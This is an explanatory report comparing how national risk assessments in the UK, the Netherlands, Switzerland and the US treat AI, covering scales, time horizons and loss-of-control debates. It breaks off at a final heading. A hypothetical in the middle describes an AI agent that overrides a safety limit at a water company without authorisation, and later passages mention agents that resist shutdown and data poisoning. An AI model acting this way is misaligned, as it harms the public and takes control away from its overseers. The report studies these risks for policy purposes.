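# AI in the UK National Risk Register and in the Dutch, Swiss and US national risk assessments

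## What a national risk assessment is and who writes the four compared here

A national risk assessment is a government's account of the disasters, accidents and attacks that could seriously harm the country. It usually puts floods, pandemics, power cuts and terrorist attacks on common scales of likelihood and impact, so that ministers, emergency planners and businesses can decide what to prepare for and in what order. The UK, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States all produce assessments broadly of this kind. Artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to assess with a method that suits floods and epidemics, and the four governments have dealt with it in different ways.

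The main purpose of a national risk assessment is to put different hazards on common scales. A health ministry knows about epidemics and an energy ministry about blackouts, but neither can easily tell which of the two should get the next share of public money. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026), the technical account of the Swiss assessment, gives limited resources as the reason for comparing hazards as objectively as possible. The UK Government makes much the same case in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which says that consistent scales let planners compare threats and set priorities.

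Governments also use these assessments to prepare for dangers they have not foreseen. Many dangers have the same consequences, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, and the UK keeps stockpiles and response teams that are useful whatever the cause. These give some protection against a danger missing from the list, though nobody has planned for its specific features.

### From a threat to a point on a matrix

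The British, Dutch and Swiss assessments follow broadly the same steps. Analysts first list threats and choose which to study in detail. In Switzerland, a hazard qualifies if it has caused an emergency there, if it has done major damage abroad and could plausibly do so at home, or if it could trigger a disaster.

"Terrorism" or "earthquake" is too vague to score, so the analysts then write a scenario, a short account of one particular event with its size, place and duration. The Swiss earthquake scenario is a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in an area dense with infrastructure. The Swiss electricity shortage scenario is a 30% loss of supply for 12 weeks in winter.

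A risk assessment depends heavily on how severe the analysts make the scenario. British officials use a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which is the worst plausible form of a risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. The Cabinet Office notes in *About the National Risk Register* that this is not a forecast of the most likely outcome. Under official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments should make the scenario "challenging yet plausible" and support it with evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent. Officials apply the same rule to every risk so that they don't compare the best case of one danger with the worst case of another.

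The Swiss instead outline three versions of each hazard, which they call significant, major and extreme, and score only the major one. That version is somewhat less severe than a British worst case. For a pandemic, UK planners assume that up to half the population falls ill, whereas the Swiss scenario has a quarter infected. A hazard's position on one country's chart therefore cannot be compared directly with its position on another's.

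A severe scenario can also be the wrong one. Before Covid-19, British planners based their pandemic scenario on influenza. Their approach now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread.

With the scenario written, experts judge how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Swiss workshops bring together between six and 25 people and mostly use the Delphi method, a way of pooling opinions in rounds. It runs as follows:

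1. Each expert writes down an estimate before hearing anyone else's, which limits the pull of the first number spoken aloud.
2. The moderators show the group the spread of estimates, and the experts explain their reasoning, starting with the lowest and the highest.
3. Anyone may then revise their figure, and the group tries to agree on one value. If it cannot, the moderators take an average or the median.

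Further workshops compare the results across all hazards and correct for panels that were unusually pessimistic or optimistic. For some hazards, such as earthquakes and heatwaves, the experts start from statistical models. Where no earlier estimate exists, as will often be the case for new technologies, they estimate the likelihood entirely by judgement.

The last step is to plot each scenario on a matrix of likelihood against impact. The worst risks score high on both. *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026), a brochure for the general public from the Federal Office for Civil Protection, ranks pandemics and electricity shortages highest for this reason. Earthquakes could be hugely destructive but are rarer.

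Deliberate attacks fit the matrix less well, since an attacker's decisions have no natural frequency. The Swiss replace likelihood with "plausibility", which covers the attacker's intent, the attacker's ability and the feasibility of the attack. The rating depends heavily on how the scenario is worded. Experts rated individual cyberattacks, which already happen regularly, as highly plausible. But the scenario they had to score was a months-long campaign against several sectors at once, which they rated only "somewhat plausible".

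### The United Kingdom

Each risk in the UK assessment has a lead government department, the ministry that handles the subject day to day. That department assesses the risk and leads the planning for it. The UK Government gives the example of a national power cut, in which the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply. Other departments would deal with the effects on their own sectors, such as hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate.

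The COBR Directorate runs the whole system. COBR is the government's crisis committee, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The Cabinet Office writes in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) that the directorate was formed in 2025 from the Resilience Directorate, which worked on long-term preparedness, and the COBR Unit, which managed crises as they happened.

Under this arrangement, the departments responsible for managing a risk also assess it. They have the expertise, but they may also have a reason to conclude that they are managing it well. Independently chaired panels of technical and scientific experts review their work, which should offset some of this bias.

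Three documents come out of the system:

- The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the classified original, which the government uses for its own planning. For the full assessment of autumn 2022, officials drew on hundreds of experts and 25,000 pieces of data.
- The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version. It first appeared in 2008, and the government published the current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. It contains 95 risks, of which 87 stand alone and eight are linked scenarios. Its intended readers are emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations more than households.
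- The Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA), which dates from July 2025, covers 26 slower-moving problems that the government keeps apart from the sudden emergencies in the register. AI is one of the 26.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch government gives the work to a standing network of research bodies and intelligence services, the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid (National Security Analysts Network). Seven organisations form its core:

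- RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment, which also houses the secretariat
- TNO, the applied research organisation
- Clingendael, an institute for international relations
- SEO, an economic research firm
- AIVD, the general intelligence and security service
- MIVD, the military intelligence service
- WODC, a research and documentation centre

Universities, companies and regional safety authorities take part when a subject requires it. The seven core members are jointly responsible for the quality of the work. The client is the NCTV, the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security.

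The main product of the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid is the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (RbRa), or government-wide risk analysis. The 2022 RbRa contains more than sixty scenarios under nine themes: climate and natural disasters; infectious diseases; major accidents; polarisation, extremism and terrorism; interference in the democratic state; international and military threats; economic threats; cyber threats; and threats to vital infrastructure. AI is neither a theme nor one of the 32 categories into which the network divides the themes. The experts met in January and February 2022, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and most of a year before the release of ChatGPT.

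The Dutch scenarios are illustrations, and the network does not try to cover every form a threat could take. Terrorism, for instance, has several scenarios, from a small attack by one person to a coordinated assault with explosives and firearms at several sites. The network leaves the government to decide whether to concentrate on the most likely threats, the most damaging ones or those that are both, and it does not assess how well the country would cope.

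The RbRa underlies the Dutch security strategy for 2023 to 2029. The analysis is four years older than the current British and Swiss editions, but the Dutch government confirmed in its international security strategy for 2026 to 2030 that both the analysis and the 2023 strategy remain the framework for all ministries. The network has supplemented the analysis once. At the NCTV's request, it reviewed two years of developments and found that the situation had worsened for many of the threats, according to *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024*, an article in the Dutch trade publication Security Management.

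### Switzerland

The Federal Office for Civil Protection, part of the defence ministry, writes the Swiss assessment alone. The assessment's legal basis is Article 8 of the federal act on civil protection. The first comprehensive edition, which save.ch dates to 2013, covered twelve hazards. The office published the fourth and current edition, *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025*, in February 2026. It covers 44 hazards, of which 16 are natural, 14 technological and 14 societal. The societal hazards include pandemics, terrorism, cyberattacks and war.

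The office revises the analysis about every five years. For this round it consulted 265 experts, 68% from the public sector, 26% from the private sector (mostly operators of critical infrastructure) and 6% from academia. Cantons, towns and companies use the results for their own planning. The national railway, for example, bases exercises on the scenarios.

The Swiss catalogue includes only hazards that fall within the remit of civil protection and its partners. This test is narrower than whether a hazard could badly damage the country, and it favours events that rescue teams can respond to.

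Choosing which risks to include also takes judgement. The Swiss and British governments both had expert advice but made different choices about data infrastructure. The Swiss dropped data centre outages from their new edition because the office thought the hazard had lost the critical relevance it had five years earlier. A few months later, the British added two data infrastructure risks to their register, one for cyberattacks and one for other disruption.

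### The United States

No single American document does the job of the British register. Three assessments share the work, and they have different authors and readers.

The closest US equivalent in form is the Strategic National Risk Assessment. FEMA, the federal disaster agency within the Department of Homeland Security, describes it in *Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA)* as an analysis of the greatest risks at national level. It helps officials set priorities for preparedness and informs risk assessment at every level of government, according to FEMA. The assessment dates from 2011 and was updated in 2015, so it is considerably older than the other documents compared here.

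The Annual Threat Assessment is much more current. The law requires one every year, and the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) issued the latest in March 2026. The National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, prepares it with all the intelligence agencies to inform policymakers, Congress and the public. It consists of written judgements arranged by type of threat and by region. Because it has no matrix and its subject is threats to national security, readers cannot use it to compare the risk of a hurricane with that of a cyberattack.

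Congress asked for the US assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. It was to cover global dangers, up to and including human extinction. The U.S. Code makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA responsible for coordinating the assessment. They were to report to committees of both houses within a year of 23 December 2022, and must do so every ten years after that.

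The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA gave the analysis to a research centre that the RAND Corporation runs for the department, as Pielke recounts in *Global Existential Risks* (The Honest Broker newsletter, 13 November 2024). The department published the result around the end of October 2024, about ten months after the statutory deadline.

A fourth document may join them, a National Risk Register that President Trump ordered in March 2025. The White House gave the national security adviser 240 days to produce it, a deadline that passed that autumn. It is unclear whether a finished register exists. It would be narrower than the British register of the same name. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) limits it to risks to national infrastructure, related systems and their users, and describes it as a guide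 to spending.

| Country | Main document | Author | Latest edition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | National Risk Register (public version of the NSRA) | Lead departments, under the COBR Directorate | July 2026 | Planning for sudden emergencies |
| UK | Chronic Risks Analysis | UK government | July 2025 | Planning for slower-moving problems |
| Netherlands | Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse | Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid | 2022 (trend analysis 2024) | Basis for the national security strategy |
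| Switzerland | Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland | Federal Office for Civil Protection | 2025 edition, published February 2026 | Basis for civil protection planning |
| US | Strategic National Risk Assessment | Department of Homeland Security, including FEMA | 2015 | Priorities for disaster preparedness |
| US | Annual Threat Assessment | National Intelligence Council with the intelligence agencies | March 2026 | Informing Congress, policymakers and the public about security threats |
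| US | Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment | RAND-operated centre, for Homeland Security and FEMA | October 2024 | Informing Congress about worldwide catastrophic and existential risk |

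## Time horizons, and whether AI counts as a sudden or a slow risk

The UK government divides national risks into acute and chronic ones, and it treats AI as chronic. An *acute risk* is a discrete, time-limited event, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, that would require an emergency response. A *chronic risk* is a continuous challenge that erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years. In its guide to the 2026 register, the government gives climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI as examples of chronic risks.

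Only acute risks get an entry and a score in the NRR. For each one, the lead department estimates the chance that the worst-case scenario will happen at least once within a fixed period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, because malicious threats can change much faster. In *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2025) described the register's risks as "likely to occur over the next two-five years". "Likely" is too strong, because any scenario with a chance above 25% gets the top score and the bottom band is for chances below 0.2%.

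AI's ranking depends heavily on the period considered. The World Economic Forum asks experts each year to rank global risks over two years and over ten. In the 2026 results, summarised in MHL News' *Global Risks in 2026*, "adverse outcomes of AI" came 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Misinformation came second on the two-year list and cyber insecurity sixth. AI contributes to both, so the two-year list already included some of its near-term harm under other names. The British register similarly covers some of AI's near-term harm under other risks.

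### How AI became a chronic risk

The UK separated discrete events from chronic risks in 2023. In that year's edition, the Cabinet Office restricted the register, and the classified assessment behind it, to discrete events that may need an emergency response. It did this to make the documents more usable for emergency planners, and promised a separate process for chronic risks. It also lengthened the period for non-malicious risks to five years, reasoning that officials could assess these with confidence that far ahead.

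AI first appeared in the UK government's *National Risk Register* in the 2023 edition, as Tech Monitor reported. The foreword mentions AI as a source of opportunities and risks. The government classed AI as a chronic risk, and stopped scoring chronic risks in the same edition.

The next edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), was published that January and contained 89 risks, none of them an AI risk. None of the eleven rows in its table of key changes since 2023 is about AI. Six months later, the separate process produced its first public result, the CRA, which has a chapter on AI.

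### The AI chapter of the Chronic Risks Analysis

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science did not use the register's method when they wrote the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. They argue in it that estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic and enduring problems. They reviewed the literature and had officials and academics challenge it, then drew on existing government scenarios and ran workshops to imagine how each risk might develop. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. The AI chapter therefore has no likelihood score, impact score or worst-case scenario.

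The chapter is four pages long. It concentrates on *frontier AI*, meaning highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks, though its authors note that many of the risks also apply to other AI systems. The harms it covers are very different in kind:

- biased or harmful outputs, which could lead to unfair decisions about vulnerable groups
- data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model learns from
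- misuse for disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud and the production of child sexual abuse material
- the use of personal and copyrighted data in training
- disruption to jobs, with lower income tax receipts if fewer people work
- greater global inequality and higher energy consumption

A diagram links AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, the dominance of global technology companies, and disproportionate harm to vulnerable people. The other two are acute. AI could help attackers carry out more sophisticated cyberattacks, and frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons", which connects it to the register's entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The diagram has only one line on the bioweapons link, which is potentially the gravest item in the chapter.

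The chapter predicts that, in the near term, AI-enabled disinformation will increase mistrust in government and the media, and that easier access to AI will help less sophisticated attackers. It lists two longer-term uncertainties: how many jobs AI will displace or create, and whether an arms race between countries will make international agreement harder. It does not discuss AI systems that act outside human control.

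Some of the evidence was already old when the chapter appeared. Its examples of what AI can do, such as passing exams and making images from text prompts, come from a 2023 government paper. The chapter also cites a 2023 source for its claim that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. At that rate, computing power would double six to eight times in two years, the register's shorter period, and so multiply by 64 to 256. Even if the true rate is much lower, the cited figure fits poorly with the chapter's description of AI as a gradual risk.

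The CRA contains instructions for a workshop in which an organisation picks several chronic risks, writes a scenario that combines them and traces the consequences 20 years ahead. In the worked example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, firms try to hire more security staff, and a shortage of skilled people leaves many firms exposed. The exercise is useful for a company, but it doesn't show a minister whether AI deserves more money than flood defences, which is the kind of comparison the register is designed for.

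### What changed in July 2026

The 2026 register adds seven risks and removes one, on Russian gas supplies, bringing the total from 89 to 95. The Cabinet Office's press release for the new edition, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), lists cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems among the additions. It links them to a "rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence". Darren Jones, the minister who presented the register to Parliament, said that AI gave criminals new ways to carry out cyberattacks.

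AI still has no entry of its own, and none of the additions the UK government has described concerns AI itself. The government continues to cite AI as an example of a chronic risk, a category it assesses separately. Its guide describes AI as making other risks worse. For example, AI can automate cyberattacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people launch them.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, all three new cyber scenarios have a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, a band that covers up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. In the water scenario, an attacker gets into the systems that control a water company's equipment and installs destructive malware. The company can no longer monitor or control its equipment, and recovery could take several months. In the data scenario,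 a sophisticated attack on one or more shared data centres lets the attacker copy customer records and intellectual property. Services return within days or weeks, but restoring the information could take years.

Two other new entries matter for AI. The first, "digital resilience failure", is a widespread IT outage with no attacker behind it, modelled on the July 2024 failure that began with the security company CrowdStrike. Infosecurity Magazine gives its likelihood as 1% to more than 25% and its impact as moderate to catastrophic, so the entry must cover outages of very different sizes. The second, on democratic interference, includes the deterioration of online information. The Cabinet Office warned on the same day that realistic deepfakes were spreading false news faster than ever. It placed that warning under longer-term challenges, although the register now has an acute entry for interference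 in democracy.

The government has also linked its lists of acute and chronic risks more closely. In October 2025 Jarvis told Parliament that policymakers were "encouraged" to consider how chronic risks might interact with acute ones. By July 2026 the government was saying that the departments responsible for each risk "must also evidence" how chronic risks, including AI, show up in acute events and make them worse. This requirement may matter more than any single new entry, because it makes departments such as energy and health consider AI whenever they update their own risks.

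### Dutch, Swiss and American horizons

The Dutch analysts estimate likelihood over five years. They also recognise *slumbering threats*, which have little immediate impact but could do considerable harm over 10 to 20 years. The British chronic risk is similar, except that it may already be doing damage, as AI-enabled fraud is. The British have kept AI in one category, but the Dutch would have to divide it, because gradual job loss could count as a slumbering threat while fraud and cyberattacks could not.

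The Dutch RbRa of 2022 has no AI category, so it did not have to classify AI as a sudden or a slow risk. The network's 2024 trend analysis has a section on AI, but that section describes recent developments.

Switzerland's rules for choosing hazards partly serve the same purpose as Britain's acute and chronic labels. AI as a general technology would be unlikely to qualify, because it is not an event that civil protection could respond to. A failure of AI software that cut off the electricity supply could easily qualify, but the Swiss would probably assess it as a power failure. Editions are about five years apart, so any judgement the Swiss make about AI also has to last until the next one.

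The US intelligence agencies write their Annual Threat Assessment in prose, without a risk matrix, so they do not have to set a period for each threat or decide whether a technology is a sudden or a slow danger. They can also revise their view every year. The separate US assessment of global catastrophic risk looks 30 years ahead, which is long enough to cover most of the risks the UK calls chronic.

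### Three cases

An AI-assisted cyberattack is the easiest case to classify. It is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, so it is an acute risk, and the register covers it. The UK government explained in the 2025 edition that officials assess the likelihood of malicious risks by weighing the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. AI affects the score mainly by raising capability. But the bands are wide, so a 6% chance and a 24% chance both score 4 out of 5. AI could therefore make an attack on the water system four times as likely without changing its position on the matrix.

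An MP asked whether the Cabinet Office had assessed the effect of AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), a written answer of 8 June about cybercrime, the minister replied that the government was working with infrastructure operators to prepare for cyber threats, and that AI capabilities were accelerating.

Gradual job loss is just as clearly a chronic risk. It has no start date, and no emergency service could respond to it. The UK government considers repetitive roles in finance and insurance especially exposed, though it thinks frontier AI could lead businesses to combine human and AI work more than to automate jobs fully. Job loss could still contribute to an acute event, since a wave of redundancies might make public disorder or industrial action more likely. Both have entries in the 2025 register, but the AI chapter's diagram shows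 no link to either.

The hard case to classify is an AI agent that exceeds its instructions inside an essential service. An *AI agent* is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, often with access to other software. Suppose a water company lets one manage its pumps to save energy, and the agent overrides a safety limit without authorisation, cutting off water to half a city. This is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, so it fully meets the definition of an acute risk.

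It is less clear which entry the incident belongs to. Nobody attacked the company, so it isn't a cyberattack. The nearest entries are water infrastructure failure and digital resilience failure, and both would give responders a reasonable plan for dealing with the consequences, such as supplying bottled water and sending tankers. Neither is designed for a system that may still be acting while engineers try to repair the damage. Responders would need to know what the agent can reach, how to cut it off safely, and whether other companies run the same model and should switch it off too.

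In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 25 February, Jarvis (2026) responded to a question about whether the next register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. He said that the government kept all risks under review and that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk. This doesn't settle whether the next edition will include such scenarios, because a technology that is a chronic risk can also cause an acute one.

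### Is "chronic" the right label?

Keeping AI out of the register makes practical sense. The register's method starts from a scenario with a size, a place and a duration, and "AI" has none of these. Biased decisions, bioweapons and lower tax receipts have almost nothing in common as emergencies, so a single score for all of them would be meaningless. Emergency planners, the register's main readers, could do little with a single entry for AI.

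The UK plans for consequences that different risks share, which also weakens the case for a separate AI entry. If the country is ready for a blackout caused by a storm or a hostile state, it is largely ready for one caused by faulty AI, so a separate entry would lengthen the register without adding much protection.

This argument is sound for the response to a disaster but weaker for the work done beforehand. A register entry gives a risk an owner, a scenario, a score and a statement of the capabilities the country would need. The CRA provides much less, and describes its measures as examples that "may not represent current government policy". Having to write an AI scenario would make a department find out, before an accident, which essential services use AI agents and who can turn them off.

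Nor does the chronic label rule out an acute entry. Several subjects are already on both British lists, as a comparison of the CRA with the 2025 register shows:

| Subject | Chronic risk in the CRA | Acute risks in the 2025 register |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Changes in the nature of terrorism | Attacks with explosives, marauding attacks and others |
| Climate | Climate change | Heatwaves, floods, drought, wildfire |
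| Animal disease | Animal diseases | Outbreaks of four named diseases, including foot and mouth |
| Plant pests | Plant pests | Outbreaks of two named pests |
| AI | Impacts from use and capability of AI | None of its own |

The treatment of animal disease is a good model for AI. Officials scored four outbreaks that they could describe precisely, rather than animal disease as a whole, and left the long-term trend to the CRA. They could similarly add one or two specific AI accidents, such as the one involving the water company's agent, and leave jobs, bias and inequality in the CRA.

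Choosing which AI accident to plan for would be difficult. Officials can estimate the size and duration of a foot and mouth outbreak from a long record of earlier ones. They have no comparable record of serious AI agent failures in essential services, so they would have to rely on expert judgement. They might choose badly, as they did when they planned for influenza before Covid-19. But they already accept this problem for other rare events. The 2025 register includes a nuclear miscalculation between foreign powers, which also lacks a comparable record.

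## How the assessments handle catastrophic AI risk

Officials who added an AI accident to a national assessment would have to score its impact. The Dutch and British impact scales both have five classes, and the top class begins far below the worst outcomes people fear from AI, such as human extinction. Many extreme cases never get a score, because each method excludes some of them before scoring.

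### The impact and likelihood scales

The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid judges each Dutch scenario against 18 criteria, grouped under six national interests such as physical security, economic security, and social and political stability. It rates each relevant criterion from class A (limited) to class E (catastrophic). For deaths and costs, each class covers amounts ten times larger than the class below. The network considers society disrupted once harm to any of the six interests reaches class C.

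British departments score seven dimensions of harm, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. The most severe consequences drive the overall score, according to the UK Government's guide to the 2026 register. The British bands below come from the register's 2025 edition. Infosecurity Magazine reports the same figures for "moderate" risks in the 2026 edition.

| Class | Dutch deaths | Dutch costs | UK deaths | UK costs |
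|---|---|---|---|---|
| A / 1 | Under 10 | Under €50 million | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| B / 2 | 10–100 | €50–500 million | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| C / 3 | 100–1,000 | €500 million–5 billion | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| D / 4 | 1,000–10,000 | €5–50 billion | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| E / 5 | Over 10,000 | Over €50 billion | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Both countries also divide likelihood into five classes. The Dutch boundaries are 0.05%, 0.5%, 5% and 50% over five years. The British boundaries in the 2026 edition are 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%.

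Because the Swiss score only the "major" version of each hazard, the extreme version has a description but no position on the matrix.

### An invented example

Suppose experts estimate a 1% chance that, within five years, faulty AI software controlling an electricity network will cause weeks of winter blackouts. The blackouts would kill 5,000 people and cost €30 billion (roughly £26 billion).

| | Dutch scale | UK scale |
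|---|---|---|
| 5,000 deaths | D, very serious | 5, catastrophic |
| €30 billion in costs | D, very serious | 5, catastrophic |
| 1% chance in five years | C, somewhat likely | On the border between 2 and 3 |

Britain puts the same disaster in its top impact class and the Netherlands puts it one class lower, although Britain has nearly four times as many people. The British likelihood score depends on rounding, because a 1% risk over five years is on the boundary between a 2 and a 3. If an attacker had caused the failure, officials would assess its likelihood over two years, the period they use for malicious risks. A steady risk of 1% over five years is about 0.4% over two, which is clearly a 2.

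### Above the top class

The top class for deaths has no upper limit, so the Dutch scale gives 10,001 deaths and human extinction the same score, E. The British scale gives extinction the same score as 1,001 deaths. Extending the Dutch scale in tenfold steps to cover the world's population would take five more classes.

This already affects ordinary entries in the British register, such as the one for a pandemic. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, noted in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* that the 2023 edition assumed a fatality rate of 2.5%. At that rate, a pandemic in which half the population fell ill would kill more than 800,000 people in the UK. The pandemic entry has an impact score of 5. In 2026, the government raised the score for a failure of water infrastructure to 5 as well, after further analysis of the effects on essential services.

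The corner of the matrix for rare catastrophes is especially hard to read because the lowest likelihood class has no lower limit except zero. Two more invented risks each have a 0.04% chance of happening in five years. One would kill 11,000 people in the Netherlands and the other would kill all 18 million. Both are A for likelihood and E for deaths, although multiplying deaths by likelihood gives about four expected deaths for the first and 7,200 for the second. The blackout, with 50 expected deaths, ranks below both on impact and above both on likelihood.

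Once a disaster is big enough to overwhelm every hospital, a finer measure of its size would hardly change emergency plans. But a minister deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know whether a risk threatens thousands of people or everyone.

British officials mainly score an event's domestic effects, even when it happens abroad, so a disaster that killed millions elsewhere but few people in the UK might not score highly for deaths. The Dutch assessment has a criterion for damage to democracy and the rule of law. Experts consider how badly, and for how long, an event impairs elected representation, public administration, public order, the courts and constitutional freedoms, so an AI system that took over decisions from officials could score highly without killing anyone. But permanent damage would still fall in the same open-ended top class.

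### Which extreme cases get a score

British officials exclude "highly unlikely" variations of a risk before they score it. The phrase is confusing because the UK government's yardstick for malicious risks defines it as a 5–25% chance, which is given the second-highest likelihood score. The excluded variations must be much less likely than that. In practice, officials and their advisers have to judge which version is the worst plausible one.

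Past data can have too much influence on that judgement. CLTR traced the 2.5% fatality rate to a 2011 influenza strategy, and quoted government advisers who had said in 2018 that a higher rate could not be ruled out. It recommended supplementing evidence from past events with an assessment of what is feasible. This advice matters even more for AI, because a catastrophe caused by AI has no precedent. Officials who require a precedent will exclude every severe AI scenario, but if they accept any conceivable scenario, they will have no obvious limit on what to include.

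The Dutch assessment treats some of these cases as *wild cards*, scenarios that are conceivable but hard to imagine. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid expects most of them to have a high impact, though their consequences are often very uncertain. It describes them in words, without scores, to supplement the scored scenarios. Low likelihood alone does not explain why they have no scores, since the lowest Dutch likelihood class already includes scenarios that experts do not consider conceivable.

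The experts can class a scenario as a wild card instead of inventing a probability they cannot defend. But wild cards are missing from the risk diagram and from the network's list of the nine scenarios with both high likelihood and high impact, so a minister who starts from that list could easily overlook them.

A gradual loss of human control would more naturally count as a slumbering threat, a category that does not get a score either. The network notes that such threats often have a tipping point, after which the problem becomes very hard to reverse. People may recognise that point only in hindsight. This description would fit a society that hands more and more decisions to AI systems until it can no longer take them back.

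### The US assessment of global catastrophic risk

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 starts with the most severe outcomes. The U.S. Code defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The invented blackout is in the highest British class but would fall far short of both definitions.

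The US assessment's 30-year horizon may also make a danger seem considerably less remote than it does to a British planner, because a constant 1% chance every five years comes to about 6% over 30 years. For AI, the chance is unlikely to stay constant, so a 30-year forecast is more uncertain.

RAND's (2024) assessment under the act covers six threats and hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, severe climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. Neither the British register nor the 2022 Dutch analysis treats AI as a separate catastrophic risk. For each hazard, the RAND assessment summarises the causes, the uncertainties and the likely change over the next decade. It estimates likelihood and consequences only "where feasible".

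That qualification lets the researchers include a hazard without giving it a number. Geologists can use traces of earlier eruptions to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Without a number for every hazard, readers cannot place all six on a common scale.

RAND found that overall global catastrophic risk had been increasing in recent years and would probably increase further over the coming decade. It also identified ways to reduce each risk. But the next assessment may be ten years away, and the judgement about AI may not stay useful that long.

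### The dispute over loss of control

Loss of control is missing from both the CRA's AI chapter and the government's account of what it added to the register in July 2026. In February, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, had asked about including it in the register. Jarvis replied that AI was a chronic risk and that the science department's own AI risk register covered loss-of-control scenarios. He did not say whether the NRR would include them, or why it should not.

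On the same day, the science department received a related question about how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister there, acknowledged in a written answer of 5 March that many experts took the possibility seriously. He described research by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems aligned with human goals. This research might help prevent a loss of control, but Narayan did not name any mechanism for coordinating the government's preparations.

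In 2023, CLTR welcomed that year's register as more transparent than its predecessors, but listed AI first among ten areas for improvement. It argued that AI belonged among the acute risks as well as the chronic ones, because AI could worsen accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation. It also wanted the separate work on chronic risks to include extreme risks and to look 15 to 25 years ahead.

The government has since acted on part of this by making departments consider AI in their acute risks and including a 20-year exercise in the CRA. It has not met the request on extreme risks in the case of AI.

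CLTR also asked what would happen if several disasters struck together, such as an attack on a NATO member, cyberattacks on electricity and telecommunications, and the release of a biological agent in London. Jarvis (2026) said in *National Security* in March that policymakers were encouraged to identify linked and compound risks at every update. Identifying these risks is important for AI because many organisations may rely on the same model, so a fault in it could disrupt hospitals, banks and water companies on the same day.

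### Single scenarios after Covid-19

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised British officials for relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, and recommended that they assess a wider range of scenarios instead. A single scenario can lead planners to prepare well for one version of a disaster and badly for the others, as happened with pandemic influenza.

The UK Government reported in July 2025 that, in response, it planned to review the method of the classified assessment from late 2025 and to examine how to make variations and additional scenarios more prominent. It was also developing a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering to test the country's capabilities against a broader range of scenarios. New groups of outside experts would challenge the assumptions behind the assessments.

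Despite these changes, the 2026 guide still presents the reasonable worst case as the basis for effective planning, though some risks in the register have more than one scenario. Officials add a second scenario when it would have substantially different effects or need different plans. Loss of control would easily meet that condition, because an AI agent that stops when told to and one that resists shutdown need very different responses.

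### The October 2026 measures

The UK government has begun planning for AI incidents but has not published a scenario for them. On 12 October 2026, Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the country had to prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions" (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Officials were developing plans with the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. In an incident, the government would need to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected.

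The Cabinet Office said in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident involving AI agents "could play out quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and that the response would require new expertise. This weakens the argument that a country prepared for ordinary blackouts and IT failures is already prepared for those caused by AI.

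The government was also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. The changes could cover how operators of essential services report near misses and share lessons from AI incidents. Near-miss reports would also help risk assessors by starting to build the record that AI accidents lack.

Other measures focused more on attackers than on loss of control. Narayan announced the extension of a programme that uses AI to find weaknesses in government software. Two pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses across 18 departments. He also said the government would explore ways to verify developers' claims about their systems.

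Narayan called the work on incidents "first steps", and the changes to the bill were only under consideration.

### Could officials write a usable scenario?

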